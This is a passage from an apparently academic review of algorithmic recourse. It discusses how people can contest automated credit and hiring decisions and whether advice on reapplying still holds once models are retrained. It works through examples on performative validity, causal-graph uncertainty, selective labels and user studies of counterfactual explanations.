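Despite this result, faithful explanations can still help people challenge the use of certain evidence or prompt a review. The result concerns only whether the model misjudged the evidence, not whether the decision-maker was entitled to use it. The person the organiser turned away because of their country of origin can object without proving that they are free of Covid. Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review. If a model favours the larger loan, that seems a good reason for a member of staff to look at the case again. Freiesleben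 and colleagues accept that such conflicts can be a starting point, but call them a weak signal because most models make errors somewhere.

### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision. One is that equally good models disagree about the applicant. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as which random numbers to start from, and these can produce models that are equally accurate overall but treat individuals differently. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, of which 60 reject an applicant and 40 approve. If rejection is correct, 40 of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 60 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. This minimum cannot exceed 50%, so disagreement can show that a refusal was close to arbitrary,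 but not that it was probably mistaken.

Another kind of evidence is an error in the applicant's data that changed the decision. An explanation faithful to the model shows whether the error mattered, as in the earlier case of the clerk's mistake about a salary. But the applicant also has to see the data, and Huang and Grote point out that asking people to check their records finds errors more reliably than hoping a counterfactual will expose them.

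The last kind is relevant evidence that the model never received. If a model flags a student's essay for cheating, the student could produce earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions are the best possible given that evidence. In practice, a bank seldom has a model that can use whatever an applicant brings, so the bank and the applicant have to negotiate.

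Like the job candidate with a low credit score, many applicants need both an explanation and outside evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. To challenge the rejections, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also needed evidence that his condition had affected his answers but had little bearing on his work. Reports from his previous jobs could help provide that evidence.

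This complicates the division that König and colleagues proposed. They were right to separate contestation from advice, but both require facts about the model and the world. Someone who argues that a refusal was mistaken also needs evidence about whether they would repay, and someone who follows advice also needs to know whether the model will accept them afterwards.

### Objections to giving two statements

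A reason and a recommendation can differ without contradicting each other. A software company might tell a candidate that it rejected them for low activity on GitHub and then advise them to get a degree. The first statement gives the reason for the rejection, and the second is about how to become more qualified. The candidate may still reasonably wonder whether a degree would have changed the decision, so the company should say whether its current model would accept someone who followed the advice.

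A related difficulty is that applicants can treat reasons as advice and borrow the missing $5,000, even if the bank recommends only getting a raise. If the bank gives full reasons, it can't hide this shortcut.

Two statements also take more work to read than one, and readers can confuse them. In a user study in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), some participants who saw how much a feature had contributed to a prediction took this as a sign of which way to change the feature. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes telling people which interpretations of a counterfactual are valid for the model in question, such as whether it will still hold when the applicant is two years older. This could prevent some mistakes, but it adds more to read. Giving audit explanations only on request, as König and colleagues suggest, would reduce the reading,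 but Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would always include the reasons. As a compromise, every refusal could include a short statement of reasons, with the rest available on request.

The most serious danger is that decision-makers will give advice instead of reasons, because advice pleases customers and may bring them back, while reasons can lead to complaints. Well-meant methods can also replace reasons with advice. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant rejected by a credit model. The four features with the highest SHAP scores included age and the share of available credit in use, but changing any one of the four alone would not have led to approval. Cheon and colleagues' method would instead list monthly income and having multiple credit lines, the only two features that could each have changed the decision alone. That list is more useful to someone planning to reapply, but it omits age, so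 it is less useful to someone who suspects discrimination.

Separating reasons from recommendations avoids this only if the decision-maker has to provide both. If it only has to provide "an explanation", it can choose whichever of the two is less likely to start an argument.

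## Whether advice still works after people follow it and the model is retrained

Advice about a loan takes time to follow. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that someone might need six months to a year to raise a credit score, and the bank may have retrained its model by then. An applicant who borrows $5,000 to reach a required balance gains nothing if the new model refuses the loan. The second position, which recommends the easiest route to acceptance, therefore depends on whether the retrained model still accepts applicants who take that route.

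### Changes that the advice did not cause

Banks retrain models because the economy shifts, they expand into new regions, or someone corrects errors in old records. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, studied these kinds of changes in data on credit, education and criminal justice. They trained a model, computed advice for the people it rejected, and trained a second model in the same way on the changed data. Then they checked whether the second model would accept people who had followed the advice. Every kind of change could invalidate advice, including advice from causal methods.

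They also argue that advice that requires less effort is more likely to fail, because it leaves applicants closer to the threshold. Causal recourse is therefore fragile for the same reason it is attractive, which is that it saves applicants effort. In the loan example, the applicant who gets a $10,000 raise reaches a total of exactly 225,000, so a new threshold of 226,000 would disqualify them. The applicant who waits for a salary of $100,000 reaches 262,500 and would still qualify after a much larger change.

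For a linear model whose threshold moves by a distance δ, Rawal and colleagues calculate that the share of advice that fails is

1 − e^(−ρδ),

where 1/ρ is the average distance by which the advice overshoots the old threshold. A move half as large as the average overshoot would invalidate 39% of the advice. (This assumes that overshoots follow an exponential distribution.) One remedy is to build in a margin. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) does this by searching for advice that would still work under a range of plausible changes to the model.

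Advice can fail even if the data stay the same, because the bank may switch to an equally accurate model that classifies the applicant differently. König and colleagues cite *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) on this problem.

### When following the advice changes the data

A margin protects against changes that are unrelated to the advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König et al.) studies changes that the advice itself causes. When many people follow the advice and reapply, their records become training data for the next model.

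They call advice performatively valid if the best possible retrained model still accepts every profile (combination of features) that the original model accepted. This has to hold whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice, and the acceptance threshold stays fixed. For any one profile, retraining replaces the old rate of favourable outcomes with a weighted average:

new rate = (n_old × p_old + n_new × p_new) / (n_old + n_new).

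Of the n_old people who had the profile without any advice, a share p_old have a favourable Y. Of the n_new people who reached it by following advice, the share is p_new. If the two shares are equal, retraining doesn't change the model's prediction for the profile. If p_new is lower, the retrained model's prediction becomes less favourable as more people follow the advice.

König and colleagues prove that the best model keeps its predictions for accepted profiles if and only if knowing whether a person acted on advice adds no information about Y beyond their current features. When no hidden factor influences two or more of the variables, this condition can fail only because the advice tells people to change effect variables or because effect variables influenced who received advice and what it recommended.

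The paper's example of a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who asks to spend a day outside shows the danger of changing an effect variable. Staff want to know whether the patient will be safe that day. They have the patient's long-run average score, which represents a cause of safety, and the result of a quick examination, which is an effect of how the patient is doing. On both scores, zero is average and higher means safer. Under the paper's equations, the best model approves the outing if the two scores add up to at least zero.

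A patient with a long-run score of −1 therefore needs +1 on the examination. Half of the patients who obtain those scores honestly are safe, compared with about 16% of patients with a long-run score of −1 who have merely learned which answers to give. Because the advice takes patients exactly to the 50% threshold, any mixture of the two groups falls below it, and the best retrained model will reject this profile even if only a handful of people followed the advice.

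### A degree that stops counting

Recommending only changes to causes is not always enough. König and colleagues show this with a hiring example in which half of the candidates have a degree. Candidates' autonomy, which the company can't observe, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A candidate without a degree is qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and a candidate with one if it is above 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree only the qualified are. The company accepts a profile if at least half of the people with that profile are qualified.

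| Profile | Share qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, active on GitHub | 55% | Accept |
| No degree, active on GitHub | 100% | Accept |
| No degree, not active on GitHub | 0% | Reject |

The company advises the rejected candidates to get a degree, which does help people become qualified. But the degree qualifies only those with autonomy above 0.45, and these candidates all have autonomy of 0.55 or less, so about 18% of them (0.10/0.55) become qualified. Everyone who gets the degree also becomes active on GitHub, so the model can no longer distinguish these candidates from earlier graduates.

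Suppose the company retrains on 1,000 people, of whom 200 followed the advice. Of the other 800, half have a degree, and 55% of those 400 graduates are qualified, which makes 220. About 36 of the 200 newcomers are qualified. The rate for the profile is now

(220 + 36) / (400 + 200) ≈ 43%,

so the new model rejects everyone with a degree and GitHub activity. It would take far fewer newcomers to do this. By the same arithmetic, the rate drops below half once they make up a little over 7% of the data.

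The newcomers have spent years on a degree that no longer gets them an interview. The 400 original graduates, who never received any advice, no longer get interviews either, and 220 of them are qualified.

The failure arises because the original model used GitHub activity. Among people without a degree, inactivity indicates low autonomy, so the company gave its advice only to people with low autonomy. Once they had the degree, their GitHub activity no longer indicated their low autonomy. König and colleagues point out that the only sure remedy is a model that doesn't use effect variables such as GitHub activity. Here, a model that used only degrees would accept all graduates and reject everyone else, which would raise the error rate among the original candidates from 22.5% to 45%.

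The example does less damage to improvement-focused recourse than it seems to. The individual version of that method would take the candidate's inactivity on GitHub into account and estimate an 18% chance that a degree would make them qualified, so it would not recommend the degree if it required even a 50% chance. The subgroup version can't use GitHub activity, because getting a degree affects it, so it would estimate a 55% chance and might recommend the degree. Requiring a 95% chance helps because newcomers of whom 95% are qualified can't pull a profile's qualification rate below 50%. But the 95% is an average over all the profiles newcomers might end up with, so the rate for a particular profile could still fall below 50%.

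For advice that changes only causes, König and colleagues prove that either of two assumptions restores performative validity.

One possible assumption is that the unobserved factors are drawn again each time someone applies. In the psychiatric example, these could include the weather and the choice of examination questions. The assumption fits lending and hiring poorly, because a person's autonomy or reliability changes little in a year.

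Alternatively, the unobserved factors may stay the same, provided that the features reveal as much about them after the action as before. Suppose, for instance, that

Y = 2 × cause + U and effect = Y + V,

where U and V are unobserved. Then effect − 2 × cause = U + V. Anyone who sees the applicant's features can work out this sum before the action, and gets the same sum afterwards, so the old application adds nothing. Many simple equations have this property, including linear ones with added noise. The degree example lacks it because every graduate is active on GitHub, whatever their autonomy. A bank would need to know a good deal about the causal process to tell which case it was in.

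### Experiments with retraining

To test their theory, König and colleagues retrained models in six settings, each with one cause variable and one effect variable. Five settings are artificial, and the sixth uses a linear causal model fitted to real data on students' first-year college grades. The researchers generated rejected applicants, computed the advice, and used the causal model to work out each person's new features and true outcome after following it. People who had followed the advice made up a third of the new training data.

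The table shows how the share of followers whom the model accepts changed after retraining, in percentage points.

| Setting | Counterfactual | Causal recourse, individual | Causal recourse, subgroup | Improvement-focused, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive noise | −94 | −93 | −90 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative noise | −85 | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise | −88 | −87 | −87 | 0 |
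| Nonlinear, multiplicative noise | −1 | −16 | −1 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | −79 | 0 |

In most settings, acceptance-focused advice would have stopped working for nearly everyone who followed it. Improvement-focused advice kept working in every setting, including the three that the second assumption doesn't cover. In the cubic setting, the individual version even made followers' new profiles a better sign of a favourable outcome than before, by an average of 21 percentage points.

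The contrast is this large partly because the researchers made the effect variable easier to change, so counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended changing it. The results therefore show what happens when the easiest advice is to change an effect, not how often that is the easiest advice in real lending. Such advice does not always fail, though. In the fourth row, the share of people with a favourable outcome fell by only 12 to 16 points on average at the followers' new profiles, and acceptance hardly changed for two of the three methods.

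König and colleagues conclude that decision-makers should recommend only actions that can make applicants more qualified. This is a problem for the second position because it gives applicants who care only about acceptance a reason to prefer advice about the world.

### Choosing the model and the advice together

König and colleagues take the first model as given and ask which advice still works after retraining. Avasarala and colleagues instead look for a performatively stable model, which stays the same when the bank deploys it, people act on the resulting advice, and the bank retrains on the new data. Retraining after people follow the advice therefore can't invalidate it.

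In their framework the score is a weighted sum of features, and people put more effort into features with larger weights. A version with a single feature, simpler than anything in the paper, shows how this works. Suppose the feature and the target both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and are equal until anyone acts, so the model gives the feature a weight w of 1. Everyone then raises the feature by a × w, which raises the target by b × w. The best weight for the new data is

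w_next = (1 + ab w²) / (1 + a² w²).

If people really improve, so that b = a, the weight stays at 1. If they only game the feature, so that b = 0, the result depends on a. With a = 1, repeated retraining takes the weight from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and it settles at about 0.68. With a = 3, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.13 and 0.87, so applicants who prepare for a model that puts a lot of weight on the feature are then scored by one that puts very little weight on it.

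This simple version overstates the problem in one way, because everyone moves by the same amount and a model with an adjustable constant could subtract the shift and leave the weight at 1. The paper's framework also gives everyone the same recommendation and has no constant term. A real bank would advise only the people it rejects, so a constant could not cancel their movements as exactly.

Avasarala and colleagues tested their method on an artificial loan dataset with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. On the Taiwanese data, full retraining settled within a few rounds however strongly people responded. On the artificial data, it did not settle when responses were strong, though adjusting the model in small steps made steady progress. In both datasets, once people had responded, the stable models predicted better than a model trained as if nobody would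 respond, and the advantage grew as responses got stronger.

For the Taiwanese clients, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the default records and used its predicted probabilities as the target. They calculated the effect of each action from a causal graph with estimated weights, so the results don't show whether people actually repaid. They measured prediction error, not how many people who followed the advice would be accepted by a retrained model. The study shows that choosing the model and the advice together can work when the causal model is right.

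### Accuracy and other applicants

Advice can make decisions less accurate even when it brings real improvement. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) proves this for cases where the model is the best possible one and the advice takes people exactly to the model's threshold.

Suppose 100 applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying, and a bank approves anyone with at least a 50% chance. The bank refuses them all and makes about 10 mistakes, because about 10 would have repaid. If advice then raises everyone's chance to 50%, the bank approves them all and about 50 default, so its mistakes rise from about 10 to about 50 even though every applicant has become far more likely to repay. If the applicants had only gamed the model, their chance of repaying would still be 10%, and about 90 would default. In one of Fokkema and colleagues' artificial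 examples, the overall error rate rises from about 12% to 31% when applicants really improve, and to 50% when they game the model.

They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. That conclusion is too strong when people really improve, because an error rate treats a wrongly refused applicant and a default as equally bad and ignores the loans that people repay. In the example, about 50 people now receive loans and repay them, up from none. A 50% threshold makes sense for a bank that earns as much on a repaid loan as it loses on a default. That bank would break even on the 100 applicants, just as it did by refusing them, so the harm from the lost accuracy falls on the 50 who default.

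The theorem also doesn't apply to advice that takes people well past the threshold. If the advice had raised everyone's chance of repaying to 95%, the bank would have made about 5 mistakes, fewer than before. Improvement-focused recourse deliberately sets this probability, but Fokkema and colleagues note that most methods don't consider it, so they would avoid the problem only by luck.

On real datasets, Fokkema and colleagues had to simulate outcomes with a separately trained classifier. Error usually rose. On census income data, with advice from Wachter and colleagues' method, it rose from 21% to 30% for a logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for a model that combines many decision trees.

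A bank that knows people will follow its advice can also raise the approval threshold in advance. If everyone within a certain distance below the threshold will move up to it, the bank can raise the threshold by that distance and approve the same people as before. If applicants only game the model, the only result is wasted effort. If they really improve, the bank gets safer borrowers, but some applicants it would have approved outright must now improve first.

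*Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) simulated the effect of 50 rounds of advice and retraining on a whole group. In each round, 5% of the people in the unfavourable class followed advice. On an artificial dataset in which the two classes overlap, even the best-performing methods for generating advice reduced the model's F-score, a common measure of accuracy, by 5 to 10 percentage points. In the worst cases, the retrained models classified nearly 25% of people differently from the originals.

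These models became more lenient, whereas those in König and colleagues' experiments became stricter. The difference seems to come from how the new data are labelled. Altmeyer and colleagues count everyone who follows the advice as a member of the favourable class, while König and colleagues work out each follower's real outcome. A bank that retrains before its new loans fall due may therefore end up with a more lenient model, then a stricter one once the defaults come in. In Altmeyer and colleagues' illustration, a university admits more students who are likely to fail, notices, and stops giving advice, which leaves later applicants worse off.

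None of these researchers observed real applicants who followed advice and reapplied. Rawal and colleagues used real changes in data, but they too only calculated the followers' new features. The studies show how advice can stop working because people follow it and the model is retrained, but a bank can't use them to estimate how likely this is. That depends partly on how many people follow the advice, and if few do, changes in the economy may matter more.

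### Honouring advice for a fixed period

A decision-maker could honour its earlier advice even after retraining its model. A bank, for example, might promise to approve anyone whose balance reaches $30,000 within a year, whatever model it uses by then. Rawal and colleagues consider it essential that decision-makers can honour their advice, because otherwise they harm applicants and lose credibility. Keeping such promises is the best defence of the second position, since applicants get what the advice led them to expect, even if the advice was to game the model.

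The price depends on how likely the followers are to repay. Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default, so that it breaks even when 90% of borrowers repay. If a share p of the followers repay, honouring the promise costs the bank an average of

$10,000 × (0.9 − p)

per follower. That is $500 if 85% repay and $3,000 if 60% do. If 95% repay, the bank gains $500. A bank that expects to pay for its promises therefore has a reason to give better advice.

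The promise also has to last long enough to be useful. A year may be enough to raise a credit score but not to earn a degree. However, a longer promise means the decision-maker spends longer applying a standard it may know is out of date. In the degree example, a company that kept its promise to all 200 newcomers would interview about 164 unqualified people.

Keeping a record of who acted on a promise would protect everyone else. The original graduates lost their interviews only because the retrained model could not distinguish them from the newcomers. A model with this record would continue to accept the original graduates, and the company would accept the newcomers because it had promised to. Once the promise expired, though, the record would count against any newcomer who had not yet reapplied.

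A promise that following advice will lead to acceptance is hardest to keep when places are limited. If a university accepts 40 of every 100 applicants, it can't promise places to all of the other 60, even if it turns away everyone it accepted the first time. In Jabbari's experiments, advising everyone who could reach the original threshold to do so hardly improved rejected applicants' overall chance of acceptance. Fonseca and colleagues also simulated new applicants joining the competition and found that advice was rarely reliable over 50 rounds.

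A university could reserve some places and promise only those, but it would then have to decide who receives a promise. Jabbari's method makes a similar choice by weighing applicants' effort against their chances. On one income dataset, it recommended action to about 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, because its calculation did not require it to treat the two groups equally.

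## Whether the causal process can be known well enough

The experiments that favoured improvement-focused advice gave the method the true causal model, which real decision-makers almost never have. König and colleagues acknowledge that even causal graphs are rarely available in practice. A bank can test its own model on altered applications, but it can't change an applicant's actual salary to see the effect on their savings, let alone on their chance of repaying.

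### Two worlds with the same data

More data would not remove the problem entirely. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that when an action affects other features, guaranteeing that it will lead to acceptance generally requires knowing the true structural equations. This holds for any amount and type of data, including data from randomised experiments.

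Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) give a simple example in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, adapted here to a training course. A lender accepts anyone who scores at least 1 on some measure. Without the course, a person's score is U, an unobserved factor that is normally distributed around 0. With the course, the score is 1 + U in one possible world and 1 − U in another. Because U is distributed symmetrically around 0, the scores of people who took the course have the same distribution in both worlds. A randomized experiment would find an average gain of 1 in either world. But an applicant who now scores 0.5 would rise to 1.5 and be accepted in the first world, and would stay at 0.5 and be rejected in the second.

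The world with 1 − U is odd, because the course harms everyone who was already scoring above 0.5. Milder versions are easy to believe, such as a basic course that helps beginners more than others. The result therefore means we can't be certain that a recommended action will help someone, though it may still be likely to.

Karimi and colleagues point out that telling such worlds apart would require seeing what the same person would have scored both with and without the course. Recourse comes close to providing this, because the same person applies before and after acting. Plečko and colleagues develop methods for learning from such pairs of applications, and allow for circumstances that change in between. In their example, a student's exam score is

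office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

where attending office hours counts as 1 and the pass mark is 1. A student who scored 0 without attending would get exactly 1 by attending, if nothing else changed. If stress and sleep vary afresh between the two attempts, the student's chance of passing is only 50%. A lender could collect pairs like this only after people had followed its advice, so the earliest applicants would bear the risk of its mistakes.

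### Allowing for uncertain equations

Since certainty is impossible, Karimi and colleagues look for actions that will probably lead to acceptance. The two methods they propose assume that the causal graph is known and that no hidden factor influences two or more features.

The averaging method also assumes that each feature equals some function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. Instead of choosing the single function that fits best, it averages over many possible functions, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. This yields a range of predictions that the applicant might receive after an action. The method recommends the cheapest action for which

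average prediction ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation,

where 0.5 is the threshold for acceptance and γ sets the degree of caution. The less certain the effects of an action are, the further it has to take the applicant past the threshold.

The subgroup method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It averages over similar people, an approach that the subgroup version of improvement-focused recourse later adopted.

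Karimi and colleagues tested both on simulated loan applications with seven features, including income, savings and education. They measured effort by the size of the recommended change, as a percentage of the feature's range.

| Basis for the advice | Accepted by a linear model | Accepted by a neural network | Effort (linear model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| One estimate, linear equations | 19% | 80% | 15.4 |
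| One estimate, flexible equations | 41% | 87% | 15.6 |
| Averaging method | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Subgroup method | 94% | 95% | 23.7 |

The single estimates probably did so badly with the linear model because the advice based on them was meant to move applicants only just past the threshold, where a small error can cause a refusal. The averaging method recovered all of the lost reliability for 14% more effort than advice based on the true equations, and the subgroup method recovered most of it for 50% more. Both methods therefore handled errors in the equations well, but the researchers supplied the correct graph and measured only whether applicants were accepted, not whether they improved.

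A correct causal model doesn't protect applicants from errors in their own records. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) proves that the advice that requires the least effort can fail under arbitrarily small uncertainty about an applicant's features.

### When the graph is wrong

An error in the causal graph can make advice useless. Suppose half of a bank's past borrowers had taken a budgeting course. Of those who had, 82% repaid, compared with 58% of those who hadn't. At least three causal explanations fit these figures exactly.

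| Causal story | Chance of repaying if someone who hasn't taken the course now takes it |
|---|---|
| The course teaches habits that help people repay. | 82% |
| The arrow runs the other way: 59% of people who are going to repay sign up, against 30% of the rest. | 58% |
| A secure job is a hidden common cause: 80% of people with one take the course and 90% repay, against 20% and 50% of people without one. | 58% |

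In the last story, half of all borrowers have secure jobs and the course has no effect on repayment. People with secure jobs make up 80% of those who took the course, so the repayment rate among those who took it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. Among those who didn't, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%.

A bank that believed the first story and wanted applicants to have at least an 80% chance of repaying would recommend the course. If either of the other stories were true, 58 of every 100 people who took it would repay, the same number as if they had not taken it. The bank could discover its mistake by comparing people with equally secure jobs, but only if it had recorded job security and thought to check. It could also offer the course to randomly chosen applicants, but to learn who repays, it would have to lend to people it would normally refuse.

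Even without hidden common causes, several causal graphs usually fit the same data. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose savings may reduce their debt, or whose debt may prevent them from saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under either graph. Sometimes no action works under both. For example, if the bank's model used only debt and the applicant could change only their savings, saving more would achieve nothing under the graph where debt drives savings.

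Li and colleagues measured how much these errors matter, using 1,000 simulated rejected applicants in each setting. With three features and six possible graphs, a method that picked one graph at random found advice for 945 people, and the advice worked for 557 of them. A method that required advice to work under all six graphs found it for 906 people, and it worked for 896 of them but took roughly a tenth more effort.

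With 20 features the results were worse. When advice had to work under every graph, only 341 people received any, and it worked for 251 of them. Relaxing the requirement to 80% of the graphs raised the number who received advice to 436, but the advice worked for only 184 of them. All 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check against the fitted causal models, so a bank that ran the same check would not have detected the failures.

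Wrong arrows did less damage in their simulated loan data. When applicants could change their savings directly, advice based on one of four graphs, picked at random, worked for 912 of the 946 people who received it. The harm depends on both which features applicants can change and how many graphs remain possible. Overconfidence can make it much worse. In a deliberately unfavourable test with 500 applicants, most of the weight went to a wrong graph that exaggerated what actions could achieve. Advice worked for only 38 of the 258 people who received it, compared with 162 of 205 when all graphs had equal weight.

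These figures also measure acceptance by the model. Advice meant to make people repay requires knowing the causal arrows into and out of repayment as well, which Li and colleagues did not have to consider. They also assume that the true graph is among the candidates and that there are no hidden common causes. In other recent work, Avasarala and colleagues take the causal model as given, and the method in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* assumes there are no hidden common causes.

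*Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) allows for confounding by calculating the lowest and highest average prediction after an action under any causal model consistent with the data. The bank can then recommend the action if even the lowest average clears the threshold. The method still needs a known graph and features with a limited number of values, and its guarantee holds only on average.

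The range can also be too wide to be useful. In the budgeting example, if hidden factors might link the course and repayment in any way, no one can tell from the records how people who skipped the course would have responded to it. Their chance of repaying after taking the course could be anything from 0% to 100%, so a cautious bank would have no advice to give about it.

### What counts as improvement

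A perfect causal graph would not help if the bank were unsure about the target, which is whether applicants will repay. A lender learns this only about the people it lends to. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made to the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub in 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. The default rate across all applicants could have been anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

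Recourse advice is meant for rejected applicants, but the evidence about what makes people repay comes from accepted applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending model is for all applicants. Retraining may not correct this. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model with a single weight receives outcomes only for the people it accepted. All of those outcomes are good, so training pushes the weight to the highest permitted value. Medicine has a related problem, because doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that unequal testing can systematically bias the labels used for training.

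A rejected applicant may not even have a value of Y to improve. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for the outcome to exist for everyone but remain hidden for people who are rejected, or to exist only for people who are accepted. For a loan, Y seems best understood as whether this person would repay this amount at this interest rate. But then the bank can also improve Y by offering a smaller or cheaper loan, and advice that lists only what the applicant should do omits that option.

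In hiring, the target is vaguer. König and colleagues count this among the open problems for their method. They avoided it in their experiment by defining the target as senior-level programming skill, but an employer who wants "suitable" people has to choose something it can record, such as managers' ratings, sales or length of service. Each choice changes what improvement means. If the target is length of service, having fewer prospects elsewhere might count as improvement, and the best advice could be not to get a degree.

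Past discrimination can distort the target as well. Suppose an employer counts people as successful if their manager rates them at 70 or more, and managers give women 5 points less than men for the same work. Women then need to do work worth 75 to count as successful, while men need only 70. Improvement-focused advice based on a flawless causal model would correctly show women how to earn a 70, but it would treat the extra 5 points of work as improvement. In other cases the records are accurate but the cause is unfair. If lenders charged one group higher interest and more of its members defaulted as a result, telling that group to become more reliable would hold borrowers responsible for a problem the lenders caused.

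The decision-maker currently settles these questions when it chooses what to record. Advice that aims only at acceptance avoids them because it makes no claim about Y. A decision-maker that tells people how to improve should at least tell them what it is measuring, so they can object to the standard as well as the decision.

### Advice without a causal model

König and colleagues argue that "guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible". Any advice about what to do relies on some belief about what the action will change. Giving people only counterfactual explanations may seem safer because these don't require a causal model, but it leaves that belief unexamined.

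An example from Plečko and colleagues illustrates the usual unstated belief. A bank lends if income exceeds spending by a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is $10,000, and an applicant earns $50,000 and spends $45,000. The obvious advice is to earn another $5,000, which assumes the applicant will spend none of the raise. If people spend 80 cents of each extra dollar, the gap grows by only 20 cents per dollar, and the applicant needs a raise of $25,000. If they spend all of it, no raise is large enough. Leaving the effect of income on spending out of the calculation amounts to assuming it is zero, which is a causal claim and probably a false one here.

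The reply succeeds against counterfactuals offered as advice, but not against those offered only as reasons. "We would have approved the same application with an income of $55,000" is true however people spend their raises, because it holds the recorded spending fixed and describes only the bank's rule. The survey by Karimi and colleagues makes the same distinction. Explaining a prediction requires knowing how it depends on the inputs, whereas recommending an action requires knowing how the inputs affect one another, which observational data alone cannot establish.

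The reply also does not show that a stated causal model is better than an unstated one. The single estimates in the loan simulation were explicit, and most of the advice based on them failed with the linear model. Stating an assumption helps because someone can then correct it. For example, an applicant who reads "we assume that you will save 30% of any raise" may know that a better job would mean paying for childcare.

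Some advice also needs much less causal knowledge. The proof that nobody can guarantee acceptance does not apply to actions that affect no other feature. Supplying a missing document or asking for a smaller loan may have almost no effect on other features, and the bank can check whether its current model would accept the new application. The bank still needs evidence about the world to claim that the action also makes repayment more likely, but it has better grounds for believing that a smaller loan is easier to repay than that a budgeting course works.

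## What people infer from explanations and do with them

A software company can truthfully tell a candidate that it would have offered an interview if they had been more active on GitHub. The candidate may conclude that posting code makes people better programmers. If applicants often draw conclusions like this, even a decision-maker that gives only reasons changes what they believe about causes. In that case, labelling reasons and recommendations separately may not stop applicants from confusing the two.

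### From the model to the world

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this in two experiments with 364 people in the UK and Ireland. Participants had to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary, and considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree. Others are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse, or have no obvious connection with it, such as owning an office plant.

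The first experiment divided 93 people into three groups. The control group heard nothing about AI. The second learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each feature to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary.

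The question about recommendations is a good test of whether people confuse the model with the world, because Tom wants a higher salary (the target Y) and gains nothing from a higher prediction Ŷ alone. The same behaviour in lending would not show a misunderstanding, since a loan applicant who changes a feature only because the model uses it may get the loan.

People who read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). But their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed beliefs about what raises pay, not just about what is associated with higher pay. The effect was small (η² = 0.03, so group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings). For degrees and working in the private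 or public sector, which people already rated highly, the groups did not differ significantly.

The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the comparison and gave half of the participants a warning that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with higher pay does not necessarily cause it. Among people who read the counterfactuals, those who also read the warning gave weaker recommendations (p = 0.01), at about the level of people who had seen only the prediction, but still recommended the changes more strongly than the control groups did. In this experiment, seeing the prediction alone also strengthened people's recommendations, and the warning did not significantly reduce that effect. Tešić and Hahn give no effect size for the warning.

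A lender could add such a warning to its letters at almost no cost, but it would probably have less effect there, because study participants saw it on a separate page and again before they answered the questions. The warning also weakened their recommendations for almost every factor, as one would expect from a message that casts doubt on all the links without identifying the real ones.

### From the world to the model

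People also use what they believe about the world to guess what a model will do. Psychologists found signs of this in four experiments that compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones (here meaning just sentences with "because", not explanations based on a causal model). Some participants used an app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and others used one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. They saw 16 decisions with explanations. A counterfactual explanation might be that a woman would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, and the matching causal one that she was under it because she had drunk little. Participants then faced 16 new cases without the app's help.

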